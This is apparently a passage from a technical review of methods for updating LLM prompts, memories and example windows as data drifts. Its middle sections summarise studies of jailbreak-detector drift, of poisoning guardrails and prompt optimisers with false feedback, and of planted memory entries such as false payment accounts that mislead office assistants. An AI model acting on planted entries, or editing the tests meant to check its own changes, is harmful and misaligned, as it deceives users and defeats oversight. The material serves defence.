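With α = 0.8 and a threshold of 1.5, an isolated error raises the integral gate's total to 1, which is too low to trigger an edit, and the total then decays. A second error immediately after the first brings it to 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 and triggers an edit. Two errors separated by two correct answers still trigger an edit, but only barely, because 0.8³ + 1 = 1.51. If the rule is right and 10% of the feedback is false, this gate calls the editor about once in 45 cases, while the proportional gate calls it once in 10.

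Xu used α = 0.9, so errors faded more slowly, and tested the gates on three toy tasks of 120 steps each. In the first, a hidden rule assigns a colour to odd and even numbers and reverses near steps 30, 60 and 90. In the second, the system guesses a hidden number between 1 and 100 that sometimes jumps. In the third, the number changes smoothly. The table shows results for the first two tasks with Qwen3-14B and 10% false feedback, averaged over five random seeds. TextGrad is an existing method in which a model criticises a prompt and then rewrites it.

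| When the system edits | Correct answers, reversing rule | Editor calls | Average error, jumping number | Editor calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 47.8% | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| Every 15 steps | 68.5% | up to 8 | 12.2 | 8 |
| After each reported error (proportional) | 90.2% | 20.2 | 4.7 | 63.8 |
| After accumulated errors (integral) | 89.7% | 10.0 | 4.4 | 39.2 |
| After accumulated errors, with rollback (derivative) | 83.3% | 7.4 | 10.7 | 18.8 |
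| TextGrad | 88.0% | about 35 | 5.2 | 105 |

Editing in response to errors worked much better than editing on a fixed schedule. On the reversing rule, waiting for a second error did not improve accuracy over editing at once, as the half-point difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. But the integral gate, which waits for the second error, needed half as many editor calls.

Immediate editing did well even though roughly half of those 20 edits must have followed a false report. At 90% accuracy with 10% false feedback, about half of all reported errors are false. The edits probably did little harm because the editor received up to eight recent cases, including correct ones, which showed that the current rule still fitted most of them. An editor given only the latest error report would probably have done more damage.

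The integral gate makes fewer model calls than TextGrad mostly because its editor needs fewer calls per edit, not because it times edits better. Xu set TextGrad to start after two reported errors, and each of its edits takes three calls. Its 35 calls therefore amount to about 12 edits, close to the integral gate's 10.

The derivative gate's rollback was less useful than it sounds. The average of five results moves in steps of 0.2, so one additional error is enough to undo an edit. If one of the five cases before an edit was a reported error, two false reports in the next five would undo even a perfect edit. At 10% false feedback, at least two of five reports are false about 8% of the time. The gate also can't edit during those five cases, which probably hurt it most on the numerical tasks, where the system has to adjust its guess repeatedly. If the world changes just after a good edit, errors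 rise and the gate restores a prompt that is even more out of date.

An operator shouldn't copy these settings directly. In the toy task, the rule reverses three times in 120 steps and each reversal makes every answer wrong, so two reported errors in a row mean a change about two times in three, compared with only one time in five in the hotel example. With α = 0.8, a threshold of 2.5 would require at least four errors.

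A single total for the whole system can miss a partly stale rule, as DDM can. In the earlier example, the outdated hotel limit causes one mistake in every 50 claims, so each mistake's effect on the total has almost disappeared before the next one occurs. If hotel claims have their own total, the gate reaches a threshold of 1.5 after four or five hotel claims on average, because half of those decisions are now wrong.

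### Making a rule earn its place

False feedback in real use is rarely as simple as a random 10%. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a study of chat logs, considers poorly written requests and refusals by the model as reasons for complaints, besides bad answers. Such complaints recur, so they can pass a check that requires a second complaint. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can turn one noisy episode into a stored skill that affects every later task that uses it.

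An operator can let the editor write a new rule straight away but keep it out of the prompt until more evidence supports it. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, do this for a guardrail, a filter that allows or refuses requests to an AI system. Users report its mistakes, and a language model turns the reports into general rules. For each rule, the system counts the reports that support it, s, and those that contradict it, c. TEPA, the method for revoking entries described earlier, estimates a rule's reliability by the average of a beta distribution. LiSA uses a pessimistic value from the same distribution, which the true reliability has only a 5% chance of falling below. With no contradictions this value is

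0.05^(1/(s + 1)),

and the rule goes into the prompt once it reaches 0.55. One supporting report gives 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61, so a rule needs five. If one report contradicts it, it needs about seven.

Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use and randomly flipped a share of the reported labels. The scores are F1, averaged over three benchmarks. ReasoningBank also turns reports into general rules but uses them immediately, and Synapse retrieves similar past cases.

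| False reports | No learning | Synapse | ReasoningBank | LiSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.891 | 0.936 | 0.962 |
| 10% | 0.818 | 0.878 | 0.882 | 0.933 |
| 20% | 0.818 | 0.863 | 0.857 | 0.917 |

Even when one in five reports was false, every method did better than not learning at all. The noise harmed general rules most, because one false report can affect many later decisions. At this noise level, LiSA scored only 0.854 without its evidence threshold. A threshold on the plain share of supporting reports gave only 0.883, because a rule with a single report in its favor has a perfect share and passes. When all the reports were true, LiSA's evidence threshold made almost no difference to the average score.

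LiSA also uses narrower rules where similar cases have different correct answers, and these rules do not have to meet the threshold. The false labels in the test were independent of one another, but five people who share a misunderstanding would meet the threshold together, as would one person with five accounts.

### When people adapt on purpose

Attackers adapt, so a system that is never updated becomes easier to get past. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used one month of data from 2023 to train a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They then left the detector unchanged. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

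Piet and colleagues retrained a jailbreak detector weekly on its own verdicts, without new human labels. This cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3% when it wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 1,000. The method retrains a classifier rather than revising text, and it works only for some kinds of drift. Piet and colleagues assume that new jailbreaks resemble earlier ones, that attackers do not design prompts to evade the detector, and that the correct label for a given prompt never changes. The last assumption would fail for an expense checker after a change in the hotel limit, and retraining the checker on its own verdicts would make it apply the old limit with more confidence.

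An attacker can teach false rules to a system that learns, either by submitting false reports or by planting a false statement in a document it reads. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that programs that rewrite prompts automatically were much more vulnerable to manipulated feedback than to harmful requests alone. They also found that marking suspect text for the rewriting program greatly reduced the effect of one such attack.

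Manipulation can make a filter too strict as well as too lax. In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail whose stored entries each pair the conditions for blocking a request with those for allowing a similar harmless one. When they poisoned 20% of the input it learned from, the share of attacks it missed rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. Counting only missed attacks would therefore have hidden most of the damage. Giving less weight to entries that nobody had vetted restored the earlier behaviour.

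### Agreement before admission

ADRAG, a system for detecting malicious requests, uses a stricter admission rule than LiSA. Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, collect labels for a request from users, operations staff and grader models. A new example enters the stored knowledge only if

- every label agrees, and
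- there are at least k labels.

If each of three labels is wrong 10% of the time, independently, all three are right in 72.9% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.1%. If the store admits an example only when all three labels agree, about one admitted example in 730 would have the wrong label, but 27% of the requests would be left out.

Requiring unanimity also lets a single hostile user who can label a request keep a correct example out. Honest labellers can do the same by accident. In the week after the hotel limit rises, some reviewers will know about it and others won't, so their labels will disagree on the claims the checker most needs to learn from. When the company has announced a change, the finance department's notice should outweigh any number of votes.

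ADRAG's published results don't show how much the admission rule helps, because the main experiments don't test it separately. The system reached 98.5% of the performance of WildGuard, a model with 7 billion weights, using a model with 149 million. But ADRAG also trains that smaller model and keeps retraining it as the stored examples change.

### Recording who supplied an entry

Each ADRAG entry also records its source, its date and a confidence score. These details matter because a false update can look exactly like a real one. For example, an email giving a supplier's new bank account number may come from the supplier or from a fraudster.

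*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measures the effect of recording where each memory entry came from. Six current models each acted as an office assistant with a long-term memory over 60 simulated sessions. Some documents contained planted entries, such as a false payment account, and later requests depended on them. In the first version, the memory had no source labels. In the second, the model could see whether each entry came from the user or from an outside document. In the third, the software also enforced the labels, so the assistant could not act on an outside entry until the user confirmed it. The table shows the share of planted entries that led to a wrong action.

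| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Seeing the label was almost enough to stop four of the six models from using untrusted entries. When a trusted and an untrusted entry were both available, all six models chose the trusted one every time they used either. Llama and GPT-6.1 Terra failed mainly by using an untrusted entry when it was the only one available. An operator who plans to rely on visible labels should test the particular model first.

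Enforcement reduces how often the models complete requests on their own, even when nobody attacks. With no planted entries, they completed 89–100% of requests correctly without involving the user when there were no labels, and 86% with enforcement. Under enforcement, each true fact from an outside document needed one exchange with the user, after which the system stored it as the user's own statement. Labels without enforcement caused a larger drop for some models. Gemini fell from 100% to 70% because the software merged the user's own statements with outside ones, and the merged entries became untrusted and later expired. The planted texts used in the attack tests were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than they did.

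Using an entry's source only to lower its search rank is a weaker protection. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tests a search that adds a trust score to the similarity score. The trust score could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175, but false entries phrased like the question gained 0.32 in similarity. Weighting trust heavily enough to stop them would also shut out true entries from untrusted sources. The paper suggests reserving a limited number of places for such entries but does not test this.

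Source records also have to be hard to forge. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), a check on sources cut the success rate of poisoned entries from about 80% to zero, but attackers who could disguise an entry as the agent's own note still sometimes succeeded.

### Testing an edit before using it

A trusted source can still supply a bad rule, and the agent itself is one such source. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, found a rule in an ACE playbook to always give an answer when finishing a task. Many tasks required no answer, but the agent gave one on 69.0% of them with this and similar rules in the prompt, compared with 37.5% without those rules. Yet ACE's reflector, which evaluates the lessons, had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. More feedback of this kind would only have increased the system's confidence in the rule.

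Their remedy is a randomised trial. They sort a playbook into eight blocks of related lessons and, for each practice task, include or leave out each block at random. A block's effect is average success with it minus average success without it. They keep the blocks that help, repeat this for several playbooks, and use fresh practice tasks to choose among the trimmed playbooks, the complete ones and no playbook. Across 19 combinations of memory system, model and benchmark, this method averaged 66.9% success, compared with 55.5% with the whole playbook, 54.1% with none and 53.8% when the agent chose the lessons itself.

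These trials need a lot of data. With 400 practice runs, the standard error of a block's effect can be as large as 5 percentage points, so the trial can't reliably detect effects much smaller than 10 points. That is why Pham and colleagues test blocks rather than single lessons. Their tasks did not drift, so an operator whose tasks do drift would have to draw the practice tasks from current cases.

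To test a single edit, an operator can run the old and new text on the same cases. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, count the wins, w, which are cases that only the new text gets right, and the losses, ℓ, which only the old text gets right. If the edit made no real difference, each win or loss would be like a coin toss. In the simplest version of the test, the probability of at least w wins is

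p = P(Binomial(w + ℓ, ½) ≥ w).

SAGE accepts an edit only if p is small and the losses are below a set limit, and it can also count each loss more heavily than a win. Eight wins and no losses give p = 0.004. Five wins and three losses give p = 0.36, although a rule based only on the average score would accept that edit.

Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, edits accepted by the average-score rule broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the cases the system had already solved. With SAGE, the range was 0% to 5.1%, and the final score was 8.7 points higher on average. Comparing the texts case by case accounted for 6.2 of those points, and the significance test added the rest.

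The test can reject a good edit that affects few cases. A random sample of 100 expense claims contains about four that depend on the hotel limit. If two of them are wrong and the new limit corrects both, the edit has two wins and no losses, and p is 0.25. The operator should add more hotel claims to the sample, because with five wins and no losses, p is 0.03.

Repeated testing on the same cases causes the opposite error, just as checking many columns for drift does. If 20 useless edits each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, assuming independent results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE doesn't control this risk over a long series of edits. Using fresh cases for each round would reduce the risk and keep the labels up to date.

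### Approval, versions and rollback

Human approval protects a system only if people read what they approve. Motwani varied how often a simulated user accepted a false entry when the software asked for confirmation. With Llama, no planted entry led to a wrong action when the user rejected every false entry, but 15.3% did when the user accepted half of the false entries they were asked about. The rate was 4.0% for GPT-6.1 Terra and below 1% for the other models, mainly because they seldom tried to act on an untrusted entry. Real people may become less careful as requests pile up, which the simulation did not model. An operator can limit confirmation requests to edits that affect payments or access.

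In *Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations to reflect evolving business needs*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends treating prompts like program code. Under this scheme, each prompt has a named owner, a version history and recorded test results, and moves through four stages: draft, review, active and archived. The software blocks any version that has not passed its tests and been approved. If a new version fails in use, the team should be able to restore the old one within minutes. The advice is sensible, but AWS gives no measurements of how much it helps.

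A language model that proposes edits must not be able to change the test they have to pass. *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robot agents, makes this an explicit rule. Each proposal lists the affected component, the evidence for the change, its intended effect and the version to restore if it fails. Before release, the change must pass a fixed set of checks, including cases with stale evidence, and be authorised.

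Restoring an earlier version of the whole prompt also removes every good edit made since. If the operator discovers that a false report arrived three weeks ago, it would be better to remove only the entries that came from it. Motwani's software can withdraw a source along with everything it influenced, but only if the agent kept the record of that source when it summarised the document in its own notes. An operator who wants this option has to keep the source attached to an entry each time the system rewrites or merges it.

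## Choosing current examples and facts at the time of use

Gates and approvals protect fixed text, which stays in the prompt until someone edits it. An operator can also keep less fixed text and have software assemble part of the prompt for each question. When a claim for a €170 hotel room arrives, for example, the software could fetch the latest decisions on similar claims, or the limit in force on the night of the stay. The answer can then change without anyone editing the fixed text, though someone still has to supply the decisions and limits.

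### Networks that take labelled rows as their prompt

The best evidence on fresh examples comes from tabular foundation models. Developers train such a model once, mostly on artificial tables, and then keep its weights fixed. Its prompt contains rows with known answers and one row without, and it returns a probability for each possible answer to that row. For example, given 1,000 past claims with the clerks' decisions, it estimates the decision on the next claim. Changing the example rows changes the estimates without retraining.

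Lourenço, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models*, split the expected error of such a network into three parts:

expected error = variance + bias² + noise.

No choice of examples removes the noise in the data, but the choice does affect variance and bias. Variance is the error that comes from which examples happen to be in the prompt, and it shrinks as more are added. Bias is systematic error, and examples from before a change increase it. Adding examples therefore helps while the data are stable, but after drift many of the extra examples are out of date.

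The simplest policy is a sliding window of the latest N labelled rows, also called a first-in-first-out window. It can lose every example of a rare answer. If clerks refuse 2% of claims, a window of 100 claims has a 13% chance of containing no refusals. Keeping a separate window for each answer, such as the last 50 approvals and the last 50 refusals, prevents this. But the oldest refusal would be about 2,500 claims old, so examples of rare answers would be the most out of date. A prompt in which half the examples are refusals may also lead the model to predict refusal too often.

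Lourenço and colleagues combined the two ideas. They kept the latest 750 rows in a plain window and 250 older ones in a second memory. When the second memory overflowed, the software dropped the oldest row from that memory's most common class. They tested this with the network TabPFN on seven real data streams, including weather records, electricity prices and smart-meter readings. They used each row first to test the network and then as an example. Average accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 78.9% for the best of six methods that grow decision trees as data arrive. The comparison did not include a plain window on its own, so it doesn't show whether the second memory helped.

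### Careful selection against the latest rows

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning*, chose the 250 older rows more carefully. Once the second memory is full, their method, CURE, adds a row only if the network's prediction for it was uncertain when the row first arrived. To make room, CURE removes one of the two most similar rows in the most common class.

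CURE beat the best tree method by up to 19.6 percentage points, but mostly because it used a newer network, TabICL. When both used the same network, CURE beat the memory designed by Lourenço and colleagues by only 0.2 to 0.5 points on six streams. These margins are slightly overstated because the score reported for each stream is the best from several uncertainty thresholds.

In *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models on Data Streams*, Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with a plain window. They tested them on five real streams with unknown drift and four artificial ones with known drift, and allowed 1,000 rows in the prompt. The table shows accuracy. The tree method is Streaming Random Patches, a group of decision trees that vote.

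| Stream | Trees | TabPFN, latest rows | TabPFN, two memories | TabICL, latest rows | TabICL, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 89.4% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| Weather | 79.4% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Smart meters | 71.7% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Webcam images of buildings | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| Body posture | 60.8% | 59.8% | 59.6% | 62.9% | 62.1% |
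| Artificial, abrupt drift | 91.4% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Artificial, gradual drift | 87.8% | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| Artificial, incremental drift | 87.4% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| Artificial, recurring drift | 74.3% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 76.7% | 76.3% |
| Average | 80.3% | 80.5% | 80.4% | 86.0% | 85.7% |

Careful selection made almost no difference, while changing the network added more than five points. Google's much larger TabFM did best, averaging 86.9% with a plain window. The four artificial streams involve different tasks, so their scores don't show which type of drift is hardest.

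Accuracy depended more on how fresh the examples were. When Verma and colleagues replaced TabICL's examples only once every 1,000 rows, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 71.0% on the smart meters and by one to three points on three other streams. Late labels had a similar effect. With labels arriving 1,000 rows late, TabICL scored 59.7% on the smart meters with a plain window and 63.8% with CURE. This was the only stream on which careful selection clearly helped. Each smart-meter row covers one household's electricity use for one day, and the task is to identify which of ten households it came from. A delay of 1,000 rows is therefore roughly 100 days, long enough for the season to change.

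These networks are also slow. TabFM took 167 milliseconds per case on a graphics processor, while the trees took 8.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. That delay hardly matters for expense claims, but it is longer than the 120 milliseconds that healthy requests took in total on the website described earlier.

### How long the window should be

A model with a short window recovers quickly from abrupt drift. Verma and colleagues changed the rule in an artificial stream and counted how many rows passed before TabICL regained 90% of its earlier accuracy. It took 60 rows with a window of 50, 203 with a window of 200, and 601 with a window of 1,000.

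Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a reason for this pattern in *Recall or Relearn?*. They prove that, under idealised conditions, a network given examples of two conflicting rules follows whichever rule has more examples. After an abrupt change, the new rule gains a majority in a full window of N examples only after N/2 new ones arrive, which is 500 for a window of 1,000.

Longer windows work better when the data changes little. On the weather stream, TabICL's accuracy rose from 78.8% with a window of 100 rows to 81.8% with 1,000. On the stream with abrupt drift, it peaked at 93.8% with 500 rows and fell to 93.5% with 1,000.

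The expense checker could use different window lengths for different subjects. About 40 in every 1,000 claims depend on the hotel limit. If that limit changed, decisions under the new limit would outnumber those under the old one in a general window of 1,000 claims only after about 500 more claims. In a separate window of the last ten claims that depend on the hotel limit, this would take six new decisions, or about 150 claims overall. However, ten examples would cover few unusual cases, such as a hotel bill without a receipt.

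In *Sparse Adaptation for In-Context Learning on Data Streams*, Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) tested windows of 100 to 5,000 rows on twelve streams. Enlarging the window reduced errors at first, but further increases helped less and could raise errors. The error rate depended more on how often the examples were refreshed than on how many there were.

The SAIL system avoids needless refreshes. It sorts the rows of each class into small clusters and rebuilds the prompt only when the relative sizes of the clusters shift or the drift detector ADWIN reports a change in the error rate. Relying on ADWIN alone gave poor accuracy. The clusters also help remove near-duplicates. In one test, SAIL scored 84.5% using all the rows since the last change. Keeping one row per cluster lowered the score by 0.8 points but cut the number of rows by 37% and the computing time by 54%.

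### When an old pattern returns

A window of recent rows loses a pattern once enough newer rows have arrived. Wu and colleagues tested what happens when such a pattern returns. Over the next 500 rows, TabPFN with a plain window was right only 17–51% of the time, compared with at least 99% when it was given stored rows from the pattern's earlier appearance. But emptying the window when the detector DDM reported drift raised accuracy to 81–88% without any stored rows.

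Stored examples are therefore most useful for patterns that take long to relearn. Suppose a pattern returns for J batches of B rows each. Let a(n) be the accuracy with n examples of the pattern, and m the number of stored examples. Wu and colleagues prove that, if the stored rows are pure and the system can clearly tell which set of examples works best, the average gain from recalling them is

(1/J) Σ max(0, a(m) − a(jB)), summed over j = 1 to J − 1,

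apart from a small term for the first batch. Take five batches of 100 rows and a stored accuracy of 95%. If relearning gives 75%, 85%, 90% and 93% after one, two, three and four batches, recall gains (20 + 10 + 5 + 2) / 5 = 7.4 points. If the first 100 rows are enough to reach 95%, it gains nothing.

The MICE system cuts the stream wherever it detects a change and stores up to twelve sets of examples. After each labelled batch, it gives the most weight to the sets that predicted that batch best, then blends their combined prediction with that of a plain window. On artificial streams with recurring patterns, MICE scored 86.4%, compared with 84.1% for emptying the window after drift and 61.9% for a plain window. Each stored set must contain only one pattern. In one test with sets fixed at 500 rows, using stored sets scored 3.1 points higher than emptying the window, but 3.7 points lower when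 the pattern changes were moved to the middle of the sets.

Across 29 real streams, MICE beat a plain window of 1,000 rows by only half a point (83.8% against 83.3%). Its largest gain, 4.7 points, came on the webcam stream, where the light follows a daily cycle. A plain window of 3,000 rows, which can hold an old pattern until it returns, beat a version of MICE on 21 of the 29 streams and took less than half the time. That version of MICE was still 0.3 points better on average because of a few streams with sharp drift.

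None of these experiments used a language model. The expense checker's prompt would contain both recent decisions and written rules, and the model could follow an outdated €150 rule even if ten recent examples contradicted it.

### Retrieving facts by date

A new hotel limit shows up only gradually in recent decisions. If the company records the limit and the date it takes effect, the software can look up the limit as soon as it applies.

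Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, tested several ways of keeping a model up to date with changing facts. They collected 513 facts from Wikipedia, dated between January 2024 and October 2025, on topics such as company leaders and sports transfers. Each fact has a subject, a relation, a value and a date, for example (world's richest person, held by, Jeff Bezos, March 5, 2024). The training data of the three models they tested ended in 2023.

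Their own method, Chronos, works as follows:

1. The model extracts the subjects and the period from the question.
2. For each subject, the software retrieves the four facts with the highest value of 0.75s + 0.25e^(−Δ/180), where s is the similarity in meaning and Δ is the number of days between the fact's date and the period.
3. The model adds relevant older facts from its own weights.
4. It then supplies a missing fact or searches for one.
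5. The software arranges everything on a timeline, with a separate chain of events for each subject. Liu and colleagues call this an event evolution graph.
6. The model answers from the timeline and the chains.

In one example, the question is which company's rising share price made Elon Musk lose the title of richest person on September 10, 2025. The retrieved facts show that Larry Ellison took the title that day and that Oracle's shares surged. In the fourth step, the model connects these facts by adding that Ellison co-founded Oracle.

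The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.1, a small open model. Knowledge editing changes selected weights to alter particular facts, and its row shows results for WISE, the best of three such methods. In repeated retrieval, the model can search again if the first results lack the answer.

| Method | Facts from before 2024 | One dated fact | Several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
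| Knowledge editing | 46.9% | 11.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8% | 80.3% | 39.9% | 17.0% |
| Repeated retrieval | 6.3% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 32.2% |
| Chronos | 50.5% | 92.4% | 63.8% | 61.0% |

Editing failed partly because later edits overwrote earlier ones. When asked who was the richest person on five different dates in 2024, the edited model answered "Elon Musk" every time, which was correct for two of the dates.

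Plain retrieval scored poorly on older facts mostly because of its instructions. The prompt limited the model to the retrieved facts, and the store held nothing from before 2024. Chronos lets the model use its own memory as well. When Liu and colleagues removed that step, GPT-4o's score on the older questions fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. An operator whose store covers only recent changes should let the model use what it already knows.

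Removing the date from the search score had a smaller effect. GPT-4o lost 4.3 points on questions about one dated fact and 11.9 points on questions about several subjects, though the 11.9-point drop amounts to only seven questions.

The scoring formula also has a flaw, because it scores a fact from just after the period as high as one from just before it. Another question is who was the richest person on August 20, 2025, and the correct answer is Musk, who had regained the title 438 days earlier, in June 2024. Ellison's entry is dated 21 days after August 20, so it gets 0.22 for its date, while Musk's gets 0.02. Both should still be among the four retrieved facts, and the timeline lets the model pick the last change before August 20. A system that used only the top result would probably name Ellison.

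### The law in force on a given date

A fact stays true until something replaces it, so a better test is whether it was in force at the time:

start date ≤ date in question < end date.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) applied this test to German law. A language model wrote questions about amended provisions, and legal experts accepted 312 of them. In one, a tenant objects by email to a lease termination in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law no longer required a signed letter as of January 1. In another, a police officer orders a blood test in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful then, but it would have been lawful after an amendment that August.

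Their software finds the date in the question, discards every version of the law that was not in force on that date, and retrieves the most relevant provisions from the rest. The table gives the share of answers that got full marks for the legal outcome, then the share that got full marks for the reasoning. Another language model marked the answers, and its scores agreed well with an expert's on a sample.

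| Questions and model | No retrieval | Web search | Dated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after training, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% / 0% | 63% / 17% | 87% / 51% |
| Law changed after training, GPT-5.1 | 40% / 0% | 47% / 3% | 83% / 50% |
| Earlier law, GPT-5.2 | 50% / 12% | 47% / 26% | 73% / 45% |
| Earlier law, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% / 4% | 64% / 42% | 79% / 53% |
| Earlier law, several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% / 0% | 64% / 32% | 74% / 29% |

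The scores without retrieval are somewhat too low because the prompt told the models to answer only from the legal texts they were given, and in this test they were given none. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, declined to answer 25 of the 113 questions about a single earlier provision.

Web search was less reliable than the dated collection, especially for older law. On a scale from 0 to 1, web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on questions set after October 2014 than on earlier ones, while the dated collection showed no significant gap. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent pages and so return the current law even when the question is about an older version.

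### What a lookup cannot settle

Dated retrieval works only if someone maintains the dates. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions of its laws, so Prior and colleagues relied on a privately run website. A company's own records may be worse. If nobody enters the new hotel limit, the software will retrieve the old €150 limit for every question. If someone enters the new limit but leaves the old one without an end date, both pass the date test, and the model has to choose between them.

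Even with the right text, the models often struggled to apply it. On questions about earlier law with several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 with dated retrieval reached the right outcome 74% of the time but gave fully correct reasoning only 29% of the time. Fully correct reasoning is a strict standard, but many outcomes were either "lawful" or "unlawful", so a model could reach the right one by luck. A rule such as "send unusual claims to a manager" is even harder to apply, because no table contains the answer. Clerks' recent decisions can show what counts as unusual, but they take time to accumulate.

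Choosing the right date can also require judgement. Prior and colleagues used questions with a date that a simple text search could find, but an expense claim may contain three dates: when the employee booked the room, stayed in it and submitted the bill. If the limit rose between the booking and the stay, someone has to write a rule for which date the software should use, and keep that rule current.

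## What revising text can and cannot do compared with retraining

An operator who has a model's weights can also train the model further when the data drift. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, by Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B under one protocol and concludes that text edits alone are not enough in most situations. Later experiments confirm the weakness they found in two popular text-editing methods, but at least one other method largely avoids it.

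### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

One of the two methods is ACE, which edits an itemised playbook. The other is GEPA, which rewrites a whole prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe it as a search that repeats three steps:

1. Pick a prompt from a pool and run the model with it on a few training cases.
2. Show a language model the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message, and have it revise the prompt.
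3. Discard the revision if it scores no better on those cases. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on a separate validation set.

In the first step, GEPA picks at random among the prompts that do best on at least one validation case, favouring those that do best on many cases. A prompt that solves an unusual case can therefore stay in use even if its average score is low. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average.

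Revising a prompt works well when the task stays the same. Across six benchmarks, GEPA, which revises prompts, raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached 48.9 and needed about six times as many trial runs. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, then adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more likely.

Harrington and colleagues also tested GRPO and three other ways of training the weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on correct answers. SDFT and SDPO are forms of self-distillation, in which the model learns from an earlier or better-informed copy of itself. The last two of the eight methods, which compress text into a small add-on or temporary weight changes, learned little in most tests.

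### Backward and forward transfer

Each method goes through a series of stages in a fixed order. At every stage it receives new training data and starts from the prompt, playbook or weights it had at the end of the previous stage. The researchers then test it on every stage, including those it has not reached yet. Let R(i, j) be the score on stage j after training on stage i, with i = 0 for the untrained model. For K stages,

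backward transfer = (1/(K − 1)) Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)], summed over k = 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = (1/(K − 1)) Σ [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)], summed over k = 2 to K.

Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after the method learned that task, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is positive if earlier stages improved the score on a task before the method trained on it.

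The first test is the sequence of tool, financial and biology tasks that Liu and colleagues later used to test EFRE. The table shows GEPA's scores when they reran it with Qwen3-8B.

| | Tool use | Financial questions | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 55.2 | 23.2 | 31.8 |
| After the tool stage | 56.3 | 22.8 | 32.2 |
| After the financial stage | 55.8 | 53.2 | 31.7 |
| After the biology stage | 57.3 | 28.1 | 36.3 |

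Backward transfer is [(57.3 − 56.3) + (28.1 − 53.2)] / 2, or about −12.1 points. Forward transfer is [(22.8 − 23.2) + (31.7 − 31.8)] / 2, or about −0.3 points. All of the forgetting was on the financial questions, which the average alone does not show.

### Forgetting is not peculiar to text

The same calculation gives mixed results for the other methods when applied to the scores from the rerun. EFRE, which chooses among several prompts, used Qwen3-8B as its editor in the rerun instead of GPT-5.6 Luna.

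| Method | What it changes | Backward transfer | Forward transfer | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Text | −12.1 | −0.3 | 40.6 |
| ACE | Text | −4.3 | +0.1 | 42.1 |
| EFRE | Text | −0.6 | +3.2 | 58.8 |
| SFT | Weights | −10.7 | −2.0 | 34.9 |
| SDFT | Weights | −1.2 | +1.7 | 58.1 |
| SDPO | Weights | −2.3 | +4.9 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | Weights | −8.5 | −2.2 | 55.6 |

Harrington and colleagues found that GEPA and ACE, which revise text, handle outdated knowledge poorly, but plain fine-tuning does worse. EFRE performs as well as the best weight-training methods. How a method updates seems to matter more than whether it updates text or weights.

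The original study used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of edited text. Liu and colleagues repeated the sequence with GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored higher throughout. During the biology stage, however, GEPA still lost 22.1 points on the financial questions and ACE lost 8.5.

Some of this forgetting may come from formatting errors. The three tasks require different answer formats (a tool call, a number in a box and a letter between tags), and an answer in the wrong format scores zero. If GEPA rewrites the prompt to require a single letter, the model can fail a financial question even though it could still do the calculation. Neither study measured how much of the forgetting came from formatting errors. An operator could avoid these errors by storing the required format separately for each type of request.

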